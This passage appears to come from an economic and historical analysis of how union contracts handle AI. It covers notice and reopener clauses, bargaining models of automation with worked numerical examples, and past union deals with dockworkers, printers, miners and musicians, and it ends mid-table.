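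A contract could remove this incentive by setting a penalty in advance. At $2,000 for each day the product ran without notice, the publisher would owe about $60,000 a month, more than the product earns. The contract could also require the employer to switch off the tool until it has served the notice period, and have an arbitrator rule on that point within a few weeks. Employers could reasonably object if the contract didn't clearly define which tools need notice, because they might owe a large sum over a routine software update.

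### Contracts that outlast the technology

The writers' and actors' agreements signed in 2026 run until the spring of 2030, and AI could change a great deal by then. One measure of its progress is the Remote Labor Index, which tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

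That rise took 13 months, two fewer than PEN Guild waited for a ruling after its first grievance. Freelance projects are more self-contained than most jobs, so the index doesn't show how much of a nurse's or reporter's work AI can do. But it suggests that people negotiating a four-year contract can't reliably predict what AI will be able to do in the contract's final year.

Like the British Columbia Institute of Technology, some newsrooms don't want AI rules in their union contracts. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, says it is too soon to make explicit guarantees. Its staff held a one-day strike in April 2026, partly over AI. The *New York Times* already forbids generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review, but it is reluctant to put that rule in a contract, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The newspaper's managers want flexibility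 as the technology changes.

The argument is weaker for a rule that the employer already follows. Managers can drop a policy whenever they like, as McClatchy did when it took down its public guidelines, but they need the union's agreement to drop a rule in a contract. That is why journalists who fear that the *Times* might one day stop reviewing AI output want the rule in writing.

#### Reopeners and shorter contracts

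A reopener clause lets one or both sides renegotiate a subject before the contract expires, either on a fixed date or after a particular event. A fixed date is easier to enforce. If the clause applies when AI "significantly changes" the work, the two sides may spend months arguing about whether it has.

The union also needs leverage when talks reopen. If the contract still bans strikes and no arbitrator can settle the new terms, the employer can attend the meetings and refuse every proposal. A reopener is much stronger if it lets the union strike over AI or send the dispute to interest arbitration. Employers may ask for something in return, because they would give up part of the labour peace they expected from a long contract. If either side can reopen the subject, the employer could also use the talks to weaken existing protections.

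Shorter contracts have a similar effect. The Ontario hospital agreement in which OPSEU failed to win an AI notice clause ends on March 31, 2027, about seven months after the arbitration board's award, according to Canadian HR Reporter, so the union can try again soon with any new evidence of how hospitals use AI. But when a short contract ends, pay and everything else must be renegotiated too, and neither side may want to do that every two years.

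#### Standing committees

Committees can respond faster than contracts can be renegotiated because they can meet every month. Employers could also use them to disclose new tools, so workers would rely less on discovering them by chance. But most committees, like Kaiser's task force, can only advise.

The University of Toronto agreed to something similar with its staff union in 2026, after the two sides narrowly avoided a strike by more than 6,100 workers. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that, under a letter of intent, the university will monitor how AI affects administrative work. The dispute began over the university's plan to save $20 million, partly by not replacing people who leave. Good records could show whether AI was taking over the vacant posts. The records wouldn't require the university to fill those posts, but the union could use this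 evidence in the next round of bargaining.

A committee would be more powerful if an arbitrator could settle its disagreements while the contract was in force. German conciliation boards already do this for monitoring technology. Few American employers are likely to accept arbitration for all AI, but more might accept it for a narrower subject such as surveillance or discipline.

#### Rules that don't name a technology

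A contract can also regulate the work itself. A rule that an editor must approve every article before publication would cover a chatbot, an AI agent or whatever replaces them, and nobody would have to decide whether a product counts as generative AI. The Canadian Union of Public Employees argues in its bargaining guide that no single AI clause can protect workers. It tells local unions to review the entire agreement and suggests using bans on contracting out to stop employers from handing members' work to AI.

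General wording also causes problems for unions. In Ontario, it was one reason the arbitration board refused OPSEU an AI clause. The McClatchy unions have to show that the scaling agent is a "major" change. The company could answer that it is only a better way to summarise articles, and executives have already described it to staff as "Grammarly on steroids".

Rules requiring human review should last longer than rules about particular products, but employers can weaken them with small changes in wording. During the Pacific Northwest talks, the union proposed that people must direct and review any content "created by" generative AI. McClatchy crossed out the sentence and suggested limiting the rule to content "substantially created" by AI, which could have exempted an article that a reporter wrote and AI then rewrote.

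Review can also become a formality. An editor with 200 AI summaries to approve in a shift would have just over two minutes for each, hardly enough to compare a summary with the original story. A contract could require that the reviewer have the time to check the work and the authority to reject it. An employer would find it harder to meet that requirement with a quick click, and it would still make sense if AI changed completely between 2026 and 2030.

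## Why would bargaining change what a firm automates?

A firm that decides alone whether to automate compares the cost of the machine with the wages it would save. It has little reason to consider what its workers would lose. Bargaining can change the decision, though not always as a union would like. Higher wages make automation more attractive to the firm, while giving workers a say over the technology can make the firm take their losses into account.

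### One firm and 100 workers

Suppose a firm pays 100 workers $60,000 a year each, or $6 million in total. (The figures are invented.) An AI system could do all their work equally well for $5 million a year, saving the firm $1 million. If the workers lost these jobs, they could each earn $40,000 a year elsewhere, which economists call their outside option. They would therefore lose $20,000 a year each, or $2 million in total.

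Whether the firm buys the system depends on what it bargains over. Arnsperger and de la Croix, in *Bargaining and equilibrium unemployment*, describe two classic models. In the right-to-manage model, which they credit to Nickell and Andrews (1983), the union and the firm settle only the wage. The firm then chooses how many people to employ and what technology to use, so it buys the system if

C < wL

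where C is the system's yearly cost, w is the wage and L is the number of workers. Here $5 million is less than $6 million, so the firm buys it. If the union had settled for $48,000, the wage bill would have been $4.8 million and the firm would have kept its workers. In this model, a higher wage speeds up automation.

In efficient bargaining, which they credit to McDonald and Solow (1981), the two sides settle wages and jobs together. Applied to technology, this means they adopt the system only if the firm gains more than the workers lose. If a is the workers' outside option, the joint gain is

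(wL − C) − (w − a)L = aL − C

The wage doesn't affect the combined gain of the firm and its workers, because it only moves money between them. Automating increases that gain only if the system costs less than the $4 million the workers could earn elsewhere. The system costs $5 million, so a firm and workers bargaining jointly would reject it. In return, the workers might have to accept a pay cut of between $10,000 and $20,000 each, which would make up for the firm's lost saving and still leave them better off than in other jobs.

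| Yearly cost of the system | Firm's saving | Workers' loss | If the firm decides alone | If the two sides decide together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | None | $2 million | Keeps the workers | Keep the workers |
| $5 million | $1 million | $2 million | Buys the system | Keep the workers |
| $3 million | $3 million | $2 million | Buys the system | Buy the system, with a buyout of $2–3 million a year |

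The two models make different predictions only while the system costs between $4 million and $6 million. If its price halved every year, it would pass through that range in about seven months, less than half the time PEN Guild waited for its ruling against Politico. After that, the firm would automate under either model, and bargaining would determine only how much the workers received.

American law may push firms towards the right-to-manage model. An employer that can argue that replacing workers with AI is not a mandatory subject of bargaining can try to keep AI out of the talks. It may also want to, since workers who fear for their jobs tend to ask for smaller raises. But tests on Canadian contracts from 1978 to 1984 favoured the efficient bargaining model, according to *Efficient and Inefficient Employment Outcomes*, so that model has some basis in practice.

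### What the example leaves out

Customers take no part in the bargaining. If the firm passed on part of its saving in lower prices, they would get a benefit that neither side had counted. They would also lose if the AI did worse work.

Future hires are also absent from the bargaining. If the firm introduces the $5 million system gradually, as people retire or resign, its current workers lose nothing and the firm saves money, so the two sides might agree. But people who would have been hired later at $60,000 now have to take jobs at $40,000, and their losses can make the agreement wasteful even though it is good for both sides.

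The example also holds the firm's output fixed, but cheaper production can increase sales. Many AI systems assist workers, and if one lets 80 people do the work of 100, employment falls unless sales rise by at least 25 percent. Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, show that a union that cares mostly about jobs has good reason to resist when sales respond weakly to lower costs. They expect more resistance from unions that organise a whole industry or craft than from a union at a single firm, because one firm can win customers from its rivals more easily than a whole industry can.

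Automation also harms people outside the firm. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy with limited capacity to retrain people, so each displaced worker lengthens the retraining queue for everyone else. In its main scenario, making the transition 70 percent shorter raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8 to 26 percent. Neither the firm nor its union would have any reason to take this longer queue into account.

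Workers who lose income spend less, and other businesses bear most of the lost sales. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), each of ten equal firms bears only a tenth of the sales that its own layoffs destroy. Severance pay reduces the problem because it makes automation more expensive and gives displaced workers money to spend. But a firm's workers have no reason to bargain on behalf of its rivals. The model assumes that displaced workers don't fully recover their income, and the problem disappears if they do.

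### Hold-up

So far, we have assumed that the firm can stop paying for the system whenever it likes. If it has to pay up front and can't get the money back, hold-up can arise.

Suppose a firm spends $10 million building an AI system that will earn it $3 million a year for five years, or $15 million in all. Once the firm has built the system, the union can demand a share of the earnings as higher pay. The firm will keep running the system even if it never recovers the full $10 million, because switching it off would lose even more. A firm that sees this coming invests only if

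(1 − b)R ≥ K

where R is the return, K is the sunk cost and b is the union's share of the return. If the union can take a fifth, the firm keeps $12 million and goes ahead. If the union can take half, the firm keeps only $7.5 million and builds nothing, although the system would have earned $5 million more than it cost. The union ends up with half of nothing.

Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, worked out the general case, in which the firm can resell some of what it bought. Resale weakens the union's position. If the system could be resold for $6 million, the two sides would bargain only over the remaining $9 million. The firm would get $6 million plus half of the $9 million, or $10.5 million, and would invest after all.

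Hold-up should therefore matter less for a firm that rents AI agents by the month than for one that trains its own model. But the renter still can't recover the money it spent on months of staff time cleaning up data and reorganising the work.

The two sides can avoid the problem by bargaining before the firm spends the money. With equal bargaining power they would split the $5 million surplus, and the union could take its $2.5 million as a one-off buyout in exchange for a promise not to seek more pay because of the system. A long contract also helps. If the agreement fixes pay for one year after the system starts, the firm keeps $3 million from that year and half of the remaining $12 million. That totals $9 million, which is less than the system costs. With two years of fixed pay, the firm keeps $10.5 million and builds the system.

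A strong union has more to gain from such a promise than a weak one. The union that can take a fifth would get $3 million if it waited until the firm had built the system, but only a fifth of the surplus, or $1 million, if it bargained first. The union that can take half would get nothing by waiting. Grout found a critical level of union power above which the union itself is worse off without a binding contract.

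Reopener clauses help a contract keep up with AI, but they may also let the union demand a larger share of the gains after the firm has invested. A reopener limited to workloads or safety would worry an investor less than one that covered pay.

Hold-up doesn't always reduce investment overall. Dowrick and Spencer mention some models in which expensive union labour encourages firms to develop labour-saving technology, and others in which firms invest more to weaken the union's position in later wage talks.

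### Do firms automate too much?

The $5 million system shows how a firm could profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. If $40,000 is a fair measure of what each worker would produce in another job, replacing all 100 frees up $4 million worth of labour, but the system costs $5 million to run.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) build a theory on cases like this. They call the extra $20,000 a rent, meaning pay above a worker's outside option that isn't a reward for scarce skill or unpleasant conditions. Firms gain the most from automating jobs with high rents, because those jobs cost the most in wages. Automation is excessive when a machine costs less than the wage but more than the worker could produce elsewhere.

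They estimate that the cost savings from automation would have raised American productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but that the loss of jobs paying more than workers could earn elsewhere offset 60 to 90 percent of this gain. On average, the jobs people lost to automation paid about 35 percent more than those alternatives.

In this theory, a union may encourage or prevent excessive automation, depending on what it bargains over. Acemoglu and Restrepo include bargaining and national union contracts among the possible sources of rents, so a union that wins high pay but leaves the technology to management may lead the firm to automate too much. They note in passing that efficient bargaining is an exception, because a union and a firm that also bargain over employment would not agree to destroy jobs wastefully.

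The size of the effect depends on how much of the pay gap is rent. If the 100 workers earn an extra $20,000 because they work nights, and would be just as happy with a daytime job at $40,000, losing the night job leaves them no worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo try to adjust for such differences, but they can't observe rents directly, so they infer them from evidence such as how rarely people quit. Pay might also fall when workers realise a machine could replace them, but the theory holds as long as pay doesn't fall far enough to save every job worth keeping.

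The think tank ITIF makes a broader objection in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), a reply to a related report by Acemoglu and two other economists. ITIF says that technology should be judged by its value to society, and that most displaced workers find new jobs. About 66 percent of those who had held their old jobs for at least three years were working again when the government surveyed them. ITIF recommends retraining people instead of holding back technology.

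The re-employment figure doesn't refute the theory, because in the example all 100 workers find new jobs and the $5 million system is still wasteful. ITIF's point about pay is stronger. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before, which suggests that many had small rents or none. But that comparison leaves out the third who were not working and those who could find only part-time jobs.

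*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), the report that ITIF was criticising, calls on governments to encourage AI that makes human expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans objects in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will do this, and that anyone who wants to steer AI should first identify what the market is pricing wrongly. The theory of rents does identify a mispricing, since the firm pays $60,000 for labour whose alternative use is worth $40,000. But the difficulty of prediction affects bargaining too. A union that thinks a system will save the firm only $1 million will fight it, and if the system would actually save $3 million, both sides may miss a deal that would have suited them.

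Bargaining can't correct every cause of excessive automation. According to the IMF's *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021), American labour faced an effective tax rate above 25 percent, while many investments in software and equipment faced less than 5 percent. A firm and its union have no reason to turn down a system just because part of the saving comes from paying less tax.

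### What workers know about the work

In the models above, the firm knows what it is buying. In practice it may not, and the people who do the job often know things that a vendor's demonstration won't reveal. Suppose the $5 million system makes mistakes that would cost the firm $1.5 million a year. The apparent saving of $1 million is then a loss of $500,000, and a firm that knew this would reject the system without any pressure from the union.

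*The Two Faces of Unionism* (Freeman and Medoff, 1979) explains why workers might not speak up by themselves. Unhappy employees can quit ("exit") or try to get conditions changed ("voice"). Someone who complains alone takes all the risk of annoying the boss, while everyone shares the benefit if the boss listens. A union spreads the risk and protects people who speak up. It can also collect the views of those who are unlikely to quit, often older workers who know the job best.

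Giving workers a voice can improve productivity, but the effect depends on how well the union and management get on. Freeman and Medoff estimated that unions raised output per worker in underground coal mines by 25 to 30 percent in 1965. For 1975, after relations had deteriorated, they estimated that unions lowered it by 20 to 25 percent.

Trust is also a problem with AI, because workers who expect to lose their jobs have good reason to say the system makes mistakes, whether or not it does, and to keep quiet about anything that would help it work. A job guarantee makes their advice more believable because the system's success no longer threatens their jobs. Kaiser's older protection against layoffs may therefore help its AI task force more than the task force's own terms do.

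Lewin criticises Freeman and Medoff for emphasising voice over power. A firm has reason to listen when workers tell it that a system will lose money. It has much less reason to listen when the system is profitable but leaves workers worse off, so workers then need some way to make it expensive for the firm to refuse.

With enough power, a union might change the kind of technology a firm chooses as well as the amount. In the theory behind *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021), unions prefer new products to new ways of saving labour. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe two imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance that illustrate a similar choice. One would guide untrained people through repairs, and the other would assist certified mechanics in diagnosing faults. If the guide saved an airline $3 million a year but cost its mechanics $2 million in pay, and the assistant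 saved $2 million at no cost to them, an airline deciding alone would choose the guide. Together, the airline and its mechanics would gain $1 million from the guide and $2 million from the assistant, so they would choose the assistant if they bargained over the decision.

### What this means for AI clauses

The table returns to the 100 workers and shows what each clause would do if the firm otherwise made the decision alone.

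| Clause | System costing $5 million a year | System costing $3 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice | Firm buys it 60 days later | Firm buys it 60 days later |
| Price of $2 million a year for using AI | Firm doesn't buy it | Firm buys it and still saves $1 million |
| Ban that the union won't lift | Firm can't use it | Firm can't use it, and the two sides miss a joint gain of $1 million |
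| Ban that the union can lift for a payment | No deal, because the firm would pay at most $1 million | Firm buys it and pays the workers $2–3 million a year |
| One-off buyout of a year's pay, $6 million in total | Firm needs six years to recover the payment | Firm needs two years to recover the payment |

The $2 million price gives the same result as efficient bargaining because it equals what the workers lose. A price of $3.5 million would block both systems, and one of $500,000 would block neither. Negotiators rarely know the right price, and it changes as other jobs become better or worse. With a ban that the union can lift, nobody needs to know the price in advance, since the firm's offer reveals something about what the system is worth.

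If the two sides could bargain freely over everything, the clauses would affect only who paid. Without a ban, the workers would have to accept lower pay to keep out the $5 million system, while a ban would let them keep it out without giving anything up. This reasoning doesn't extend neatly to staffing rules. McDonald and Solow suggested that a union and a firm could come close to an efficient bargain by agreeing on wages and the number of workers per machine, but *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture* (Clark, 1990) showed that this isn't generally true.

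Notice can be more useful than it looks in the table if it comes before the firm signs a contract with a vendor. Workers can then point out flaws in time, and the two sides can agree on a buyout before any money is sunk. Once the firm has paid, the same 60 days' notice may only cause a delay. The risk of hold-up is also greater if the union can refuse consent after the firm has paid, or if the collective agreement leaves the price of using AI to later talks. Setting the price in the agreement avoids this because the firm can plan for it.

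Buyouts can make a union more willing to accept technology but the firm less eager to buy it. Lommerud and Straume (2010), in *Employment protection versus flexicurity*, find that legal barriers to layoffs have a similar effect. They discourage firms from adopting labour-saving technology but make a union that can veto it less opposed. Better outside options for workers make both sides more willing to adopt. If the 100 workers could earn $55,000 elsewhere, their loss would fall to $500,000, and even the $5 million system would be worth adopting.

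Retraining could have that effect if it led to better-paid jobs. An early-retirement buyout wouldn't raise anyone's outside pay, and the firm might lose the people who could best tell it where the system goes wrong.

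## What did past buyouts, income guarantees and retraining achieve?

Since the 1940s, American unions have accepted new technology in exchange for money or job guarantees. In the most successful deals, employers modernised and existing workers kept their incomes until they retired, but people who might have joined the trade later got nothing. The coal miners' union helped bring in machines that put hundreds of thousands of miners out of work. Retraining has a weaker record than cash or guarantees, partly because it seldom came with a job at the end.

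### Dockworkers on the West Coast

In the 1950s, longshoremen on the Pacific coast worked under rules that protected jobs by slowing the work. A sling load of many common goods could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Longshoremen had to restack goods from one pallet onto another on the dock before loading them. Each hatch of a ship had eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked.

These rules also made ships expensive compared with trucks and trains. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) reports that in 1957 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) decided that change was inevitable and that it would do better to sell its rules than lose them.

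The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out the terms of the sale, which took place in October 1960. The association bargains for the shipping and cargo-handling companies. The union let these companies bring in machinery, stop the double handling and cut the minimum crew in the hold from eight to four, with extra men when cargo had to be moved by hand. The union kept the safety rules and a ban on "speed up", an onerous workload for an individual worker.

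In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, about 5 percent of what they spent on longshore labour in 1960. With $1.5 million they had already paid in, the fund totalled $29 million. Each year, $3 million went to early retirement, lump sums and death benefits, and $2 million backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week. The settlement also barred layoffs caused by automation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966).

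The guarantee applied only if hours fell because of the new methods, not because of a slump in trade, and payments would shrink if the fund ran short. It covered only men who were already fully registered. According to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, an account hostile to the union's leaders, lower-ranked "B men" and casual workers got no share of the fund, although they did much of the work in the hold, where the pace increased most.

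Nobody needed the guarantee before the agreement expired in 1966. Longshoremen moved about 40 percent more cargo per hour than in 1960, but trade grew so fast that total hours also rose, from 23.8 million to 26.7 million. The union and the employers distributed the unspent money, and 8,726 longshoremen got $1,223 each. Keesling cites an estimate that the employers had gained $120 million. If that is what they had left after paying into the fund, the fund received about a fifth of the total gain.

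#### The 1966 renewal and the arrival of containers

The renewal was worth $34.5 million over five years, but it dropped the wage guarantee. Its main purpose was to persuade older men to leave. A longshoreman aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could retire with $13,000, almost two years' full-time pay at the 1965 basic rate. This sum fell by $83.33 for each month he stayed after qualifying, up to a total of $3,000.

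The penalty was included because the 1960 terms had turned out to reward waiting. A man who qualified under those terms was due $7,920, but he could get $13,000 if he kept working until July 1966. Any union that negotiates a series of buyouts may face this problem, because members who expect a better offer have good reason to turn down the current one.

Containers then reduced the amount of work, as the union had feared in 1960. Total hours worked halved between 1969 and 1975, even though the ports handled more cargo. The wage guarantee would have been most useful in these years, but the union had given it up in 1966.

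Pacific longshore workers regained a pay guarantee only after the longest longshore strike in American history, which closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The dispute was largely about who would pack and unpack containers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974), the settlement guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week and extended the guarantee to Class B workers, at 18 hours. The employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay a tax on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck the tax down within months.

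The coast's agreements covered about 18,000 workers in 1958 and 13,000 in 1973. Those who remained did well. By 1977 an hour of longshore labour cost employers almost four times as much as in 1960, before adjusting for inflation. Workers also moved more than five times as much cargo per hour, so the labour cost per ton fell by a third.

#### The 2008 terms on robots

In 2008 the ILWU accepted the employers' right to run automated terminals, where robotic equipment moves the containers. The contract states that such technology will replace some equipment operators. In exchange, the union got the work of maintaining and repairing the new machines, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019).

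The union received work instead of money, which helps it keep members and dues. But a crane driver may not be able to repair a robot, so the new jobs may not go to the people who lose the old ones.

Employers were slow to use their new right to automate. The first automated equipment reached the Port of Los Angeles in 2014, and Justie, Koonse and colleagues later found some automation at three of the 12 terminals in Los Angeles and neighbouring Long Beach. Some members never accepted the bargain, and in 2019 the union's Los Angeles local tried to stop another terminal from automating by appealing against its building permit.

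The employers and the union disagree about how automation affected jobs. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a report the employers commissioned, found that automation had added work at the two ports. A study for the union found that two automated terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain.

Both could be right, because an automated terminal may need fewer people for each container while the ports as a whole hire more as trade grows. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the state of trade when automation arrives may affect jobs more than the automation itself. The savings from automation are also uncertain. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the GAO, the federal government's audit office, reports that one port's automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional machines.

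### Royalties and guaranteed income on the East Coast

Containers also put many longshoremen out of work on the Atlantic coast, where they belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In New York, the union and the employers responded with a guaranteed annual income. The plan topped up a longshoreman's wages and government benefits to a fixed yearly minimum, as federal appeals judge Mahoney explained in a later case. Because unemployment benefits counted towards the minimum, the public paid for part of the guaranteed income.

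Employers also paid container royalties, which gave longshoremen as a group income from the technology that was replacing them. These arrangements lasted for decades. The 2004 to 2010 agreement between the New York Shipping Association and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) still had separate funds for royalties and guaranteed income. The union's current contract, which also limits automation, gives it the full royalties, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

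A royalty works well in a growing business. If an employer pays $1 a container and traffic doubles while the number of longshoremen falls by half, the fund's income per longshoreman quadruples. The remaining members then have less reason to want newcomers, who would reduce their share.

### New York's printers

Newspaper printers used to set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. By the early 1970s, computers and photographic typesetting could do the same work with far fewer people.

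New York's printers had held out for years. According to *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012), they struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, which shut seven newspapers and helped put four of them out of business. Their union also demanded half the wage savings from a computer that the *New York Post* wanted to install. Time's *Unions* reported that the *Post* was short of money and gave up the computer instead.

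By 1974 the printers had much less power. When they struck the *Daily News* in May, the paper still printed two million copies a day, according to History of Information. Members of other unions crossed the picket line, and some did the printers' work.

Two months later, the union signed an eleven-year contract that let the newspapers automate as they pleased. In return, the contract guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *New York Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In an account published by History Matters, one printer called the contract "kind of a miracle" and said the guarantee would last as long as he and his colleagues wanted to work, even after the contract expired. Union members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

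The *Daily News* had just shown that it could print without its printers, so it isn't obvious why the publishers paid so much. They may not have wanted to rely on managers and borrowed staff for years, even if that could get a newspaper through a strike. The cost of the guarantee was also limited, because the publishers knew how many people it covered and that the number could only fall.

The *Times* printed its last Linotype edition in July 1978, four years after the deal. Printers at the *Washington Post* won a similar guarantee in 1974, when the paper employed about 1,000 of them. The postal workers' union describes that contract as recognising that the craft would inevitably disappear (APWU, 2003). The guarantees gave printers a secure end to their careers, but nobody could enter the trade after them.

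### Royalties for miners and musicians

In the late 1940s, John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, decided to use the union's power to encourage mechanisation, according to e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia. Coal was losing customers to oil, and Lewis believed that only mechanised mines could afford good wages. He expected mechanisation to leave fewer miners on higher pay.

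The March 1950 agreement ended a strike by 370,000 miners. It raised their pay by 70 cents a day and the employers' payments to the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Signature By Union And Owners SETTLEMENT OF STRIKE*. A later contract raised pay by another $1.90 a day and the fund payments by another 10 cents a ton, according to Time.

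This royalty did nothing to slow mechanisation, because mines paid it on each ton of coal, however many miners they employed. Suppose 200 miners dig 1,000 tons a day and a machine lets 100 miners dig the same amount. At 30 cents a ton, the mine pays a royalty of $300 a day in both cases. Higher wages, meanwhile, gave mines more reason to buy machines. The fund kept its income as jobs disappeared, but that income depended on how much coal people bought.

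Coal output fell by 20 percent in the decade after the 1950 agreement, while prices stayed stable and wages rose, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*. About 350,000 miners lost their jobs between the Second World War and 1960, most of them after the agreement. Lewis had won a welfare fund and higher pay for the miners who stayed, but no wage guarantee like the one the dockworkers got ten years later. Coal might have lost many of these jobs anyway, because oil was cheaper and cleaner to handle, but the agreement left most of the hardship to the miners who lost their jobs.

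#### The musicians' recording ban

Records and radio let one performance replace many live ones. In August 1942 James Petrillo, the president of the American Federation of Musicians, banned his members from making records. The ban lasted more than 27 months and cost them millions of dollars in wages, according to *Another take on James Petrillo*, an article from Local 802, the federation's New York local.

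In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban if record companies paid it a fixed royalty, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control, according to Local 802 AFM's *The silence was deafening*.

The older record companies could wait to settle because they had old recordings to sell, which newer companies lacked. Decca settled in September 1943, agreeing with the union on a fixed fee for each record. RCA and Columbia, the two largest companies, held out until November 1944. According to WorldHistory.us, they gave in because the government had begun that summer to lift wartime limits on shellac, the material for making records, and they feared that Decca would flood the market. The companies that settled paid between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record.

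These royalties went to a fund that Petrillo controlled and used to promote live music, not to the musicians who made the records. He expected the fund to bring in $4 million a year, according to the Motion Picture Herald (1944). Spending the money this way made some sense, since the people whom records put out of work were mostly not the ones making them. But the recording musicians had given up more than two years' income from records and got nothing directly in return.

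The ban may also have hurt the kind of music it was supposed to protect. Singers became more popular while the big bands couldn't record, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. The war had already weakened the bands, so the ban was at most one cause of their decline. The fund still operates.

Film studios are in a similar position to the record companies that had old recordings to sell. A strike can stop new work by actors and writers, but studios still own their existing films and scripts and may license them for AI training.

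### Retraining at Armour and the carmakers' Jobs Bank

Armour, one of the largest American meatpackers, modernised its operations and closed plants in the 1950s and 1960s. From 1959 it paid for an Automation Committee with members from the company, the unions and outside. The committee studied ways to help people who lost their jobs and worked directly with them at several of the closed plants, according to SNAC's *Records, 1959-1970*, an archive catalogue.

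The committee could help people look for work or learn a trade, but it couldn't keep a plant open or influence Armour's competitors. Over the following decades, the industry moved from old factories in cities such as Chicago to new plants in states such as Nebraska. Some companies reopened plants with lower pay and no union protection. Wilson, another large meatpacker, cut pay at a pork plant from $10.69 to $6.50 an hour after declaring bankruptcy in 1983, according to Bunk's *The Industry that Stayed*. Workers who stayed at that plant lost almost 40 percent of their hourly wage, and retraining for another job in the industry would not have helped.

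In 1984 the United Auto Workers let General Motors, Ford and Chrysler bring in more automation in exchange for "jobs banks", according to *Breaking the Bank*, an editorial in the trade magazine *Assembly*. Workers in the banks kept their pay and benefits while they studied, did community service or just waited at the factory. The companies expected to grow and take these workers back.

GM's jobs bank covered people who lost their jobs for any reason except falling car sales, according to *GM ends its jobs bank program* (Milne-Tyte, 2009). The dockworkers' guarantee of 1960 had almost the same exception. Employers in both industries agreed to protect workers who lost work to machines, but not those who lost it because business fell.

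The exception didn't keep the jobs banks open when the market collapsed. The federal government lent GM and Chrysler $17.4 billion on condition that they abolish them. GM closed its bank in February 2009, and the 1,600 people still in it moved to unemployment pay with a company supplement, according to *UAW agrees to drop jobs bank at General Motors* (2009). Their income fell from nearly 100 percent of normal wages to about 72 percent.

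By then, the bank was probably contributing little to GM's crisis. Even at an assumed $100,000 per person, it would have cost $160 million a year, less than 1 percent of the loans. But paying people who had no work was hard to defend while GM was asking for public money. The guarantee also depended on GM's ability to keep paying, whereas the dockworkers' money was in a separate fund that the union helped run.

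### Does retraining work?

The main American programme for training people who have lost their jobs comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed about 23 million records of people who took part, mostly between 2017 and 2023.

Most got only lighter help, such as job search assistance, and about 5 percent received any retraining. Among people with usable records, 27 percent ended up in the same occupation as before and 45 percent in the same industry. To measure success, Jacobs and Canedy built an index from –1 to 1, based half on the change in a person's wages and half on whether their new work was less routine. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change.

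Even this is probably too favourable, because the index leaves out people who didn't find work. There was also no comparison group, so some people's earnings may have risen simply because they had joined at a low point. Earlier trials that compared participants with similar people found no statistically significant gains in employment or pay.

Low spending may be part of the problem. The programme's training vouchers go to about 200,000 people a year and cost $500 million, or about $2,500 a person, which won't pay for much training for a new career. Participants have to choose among more than 75,000 courses with little information about how well they work. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant.

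Employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, had better results. This may be partly because employers choose the most promising applicants, but an apprentice also has a job from the start and learns what that employer needs. Only 2 percent of the programme's training involved apprenticeships.

This suggests that a union should negotiate for jobs before training. An employer that promises only to train displaced clerks can do so by paying for a class. If it promises to train 50 of them for named vacancies and hire those who pass, it has to find the vacancies first. The 2008 dock agreement came close to this by reserving repair work for the union, but it did not guarantee that work to the operators whom robots replaced.

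Retraining for AI is harder still because nobody can be sure which jobs are safe. Jacobs and Canedy count a move into less routine work as a success, but acknowledge that such work may be more exposed to AI. A factory worker who became a bookkeeper, for example, could face automation a second time.

Success also declined with age. Jacobs and Canedy mention research on wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job. Wage insurance appears to raise employment in the short run and total earnings over time. A union could negotiate something similar for older members, who have less time to recover the cost of learning a new trade.

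### Did current workers gain at newcomers' expense?

The record only partly supports the common view that unions making these deals protected their existing members, shut out newcomers and shrank.

| Group | Existing workers | Newcomers | Size of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
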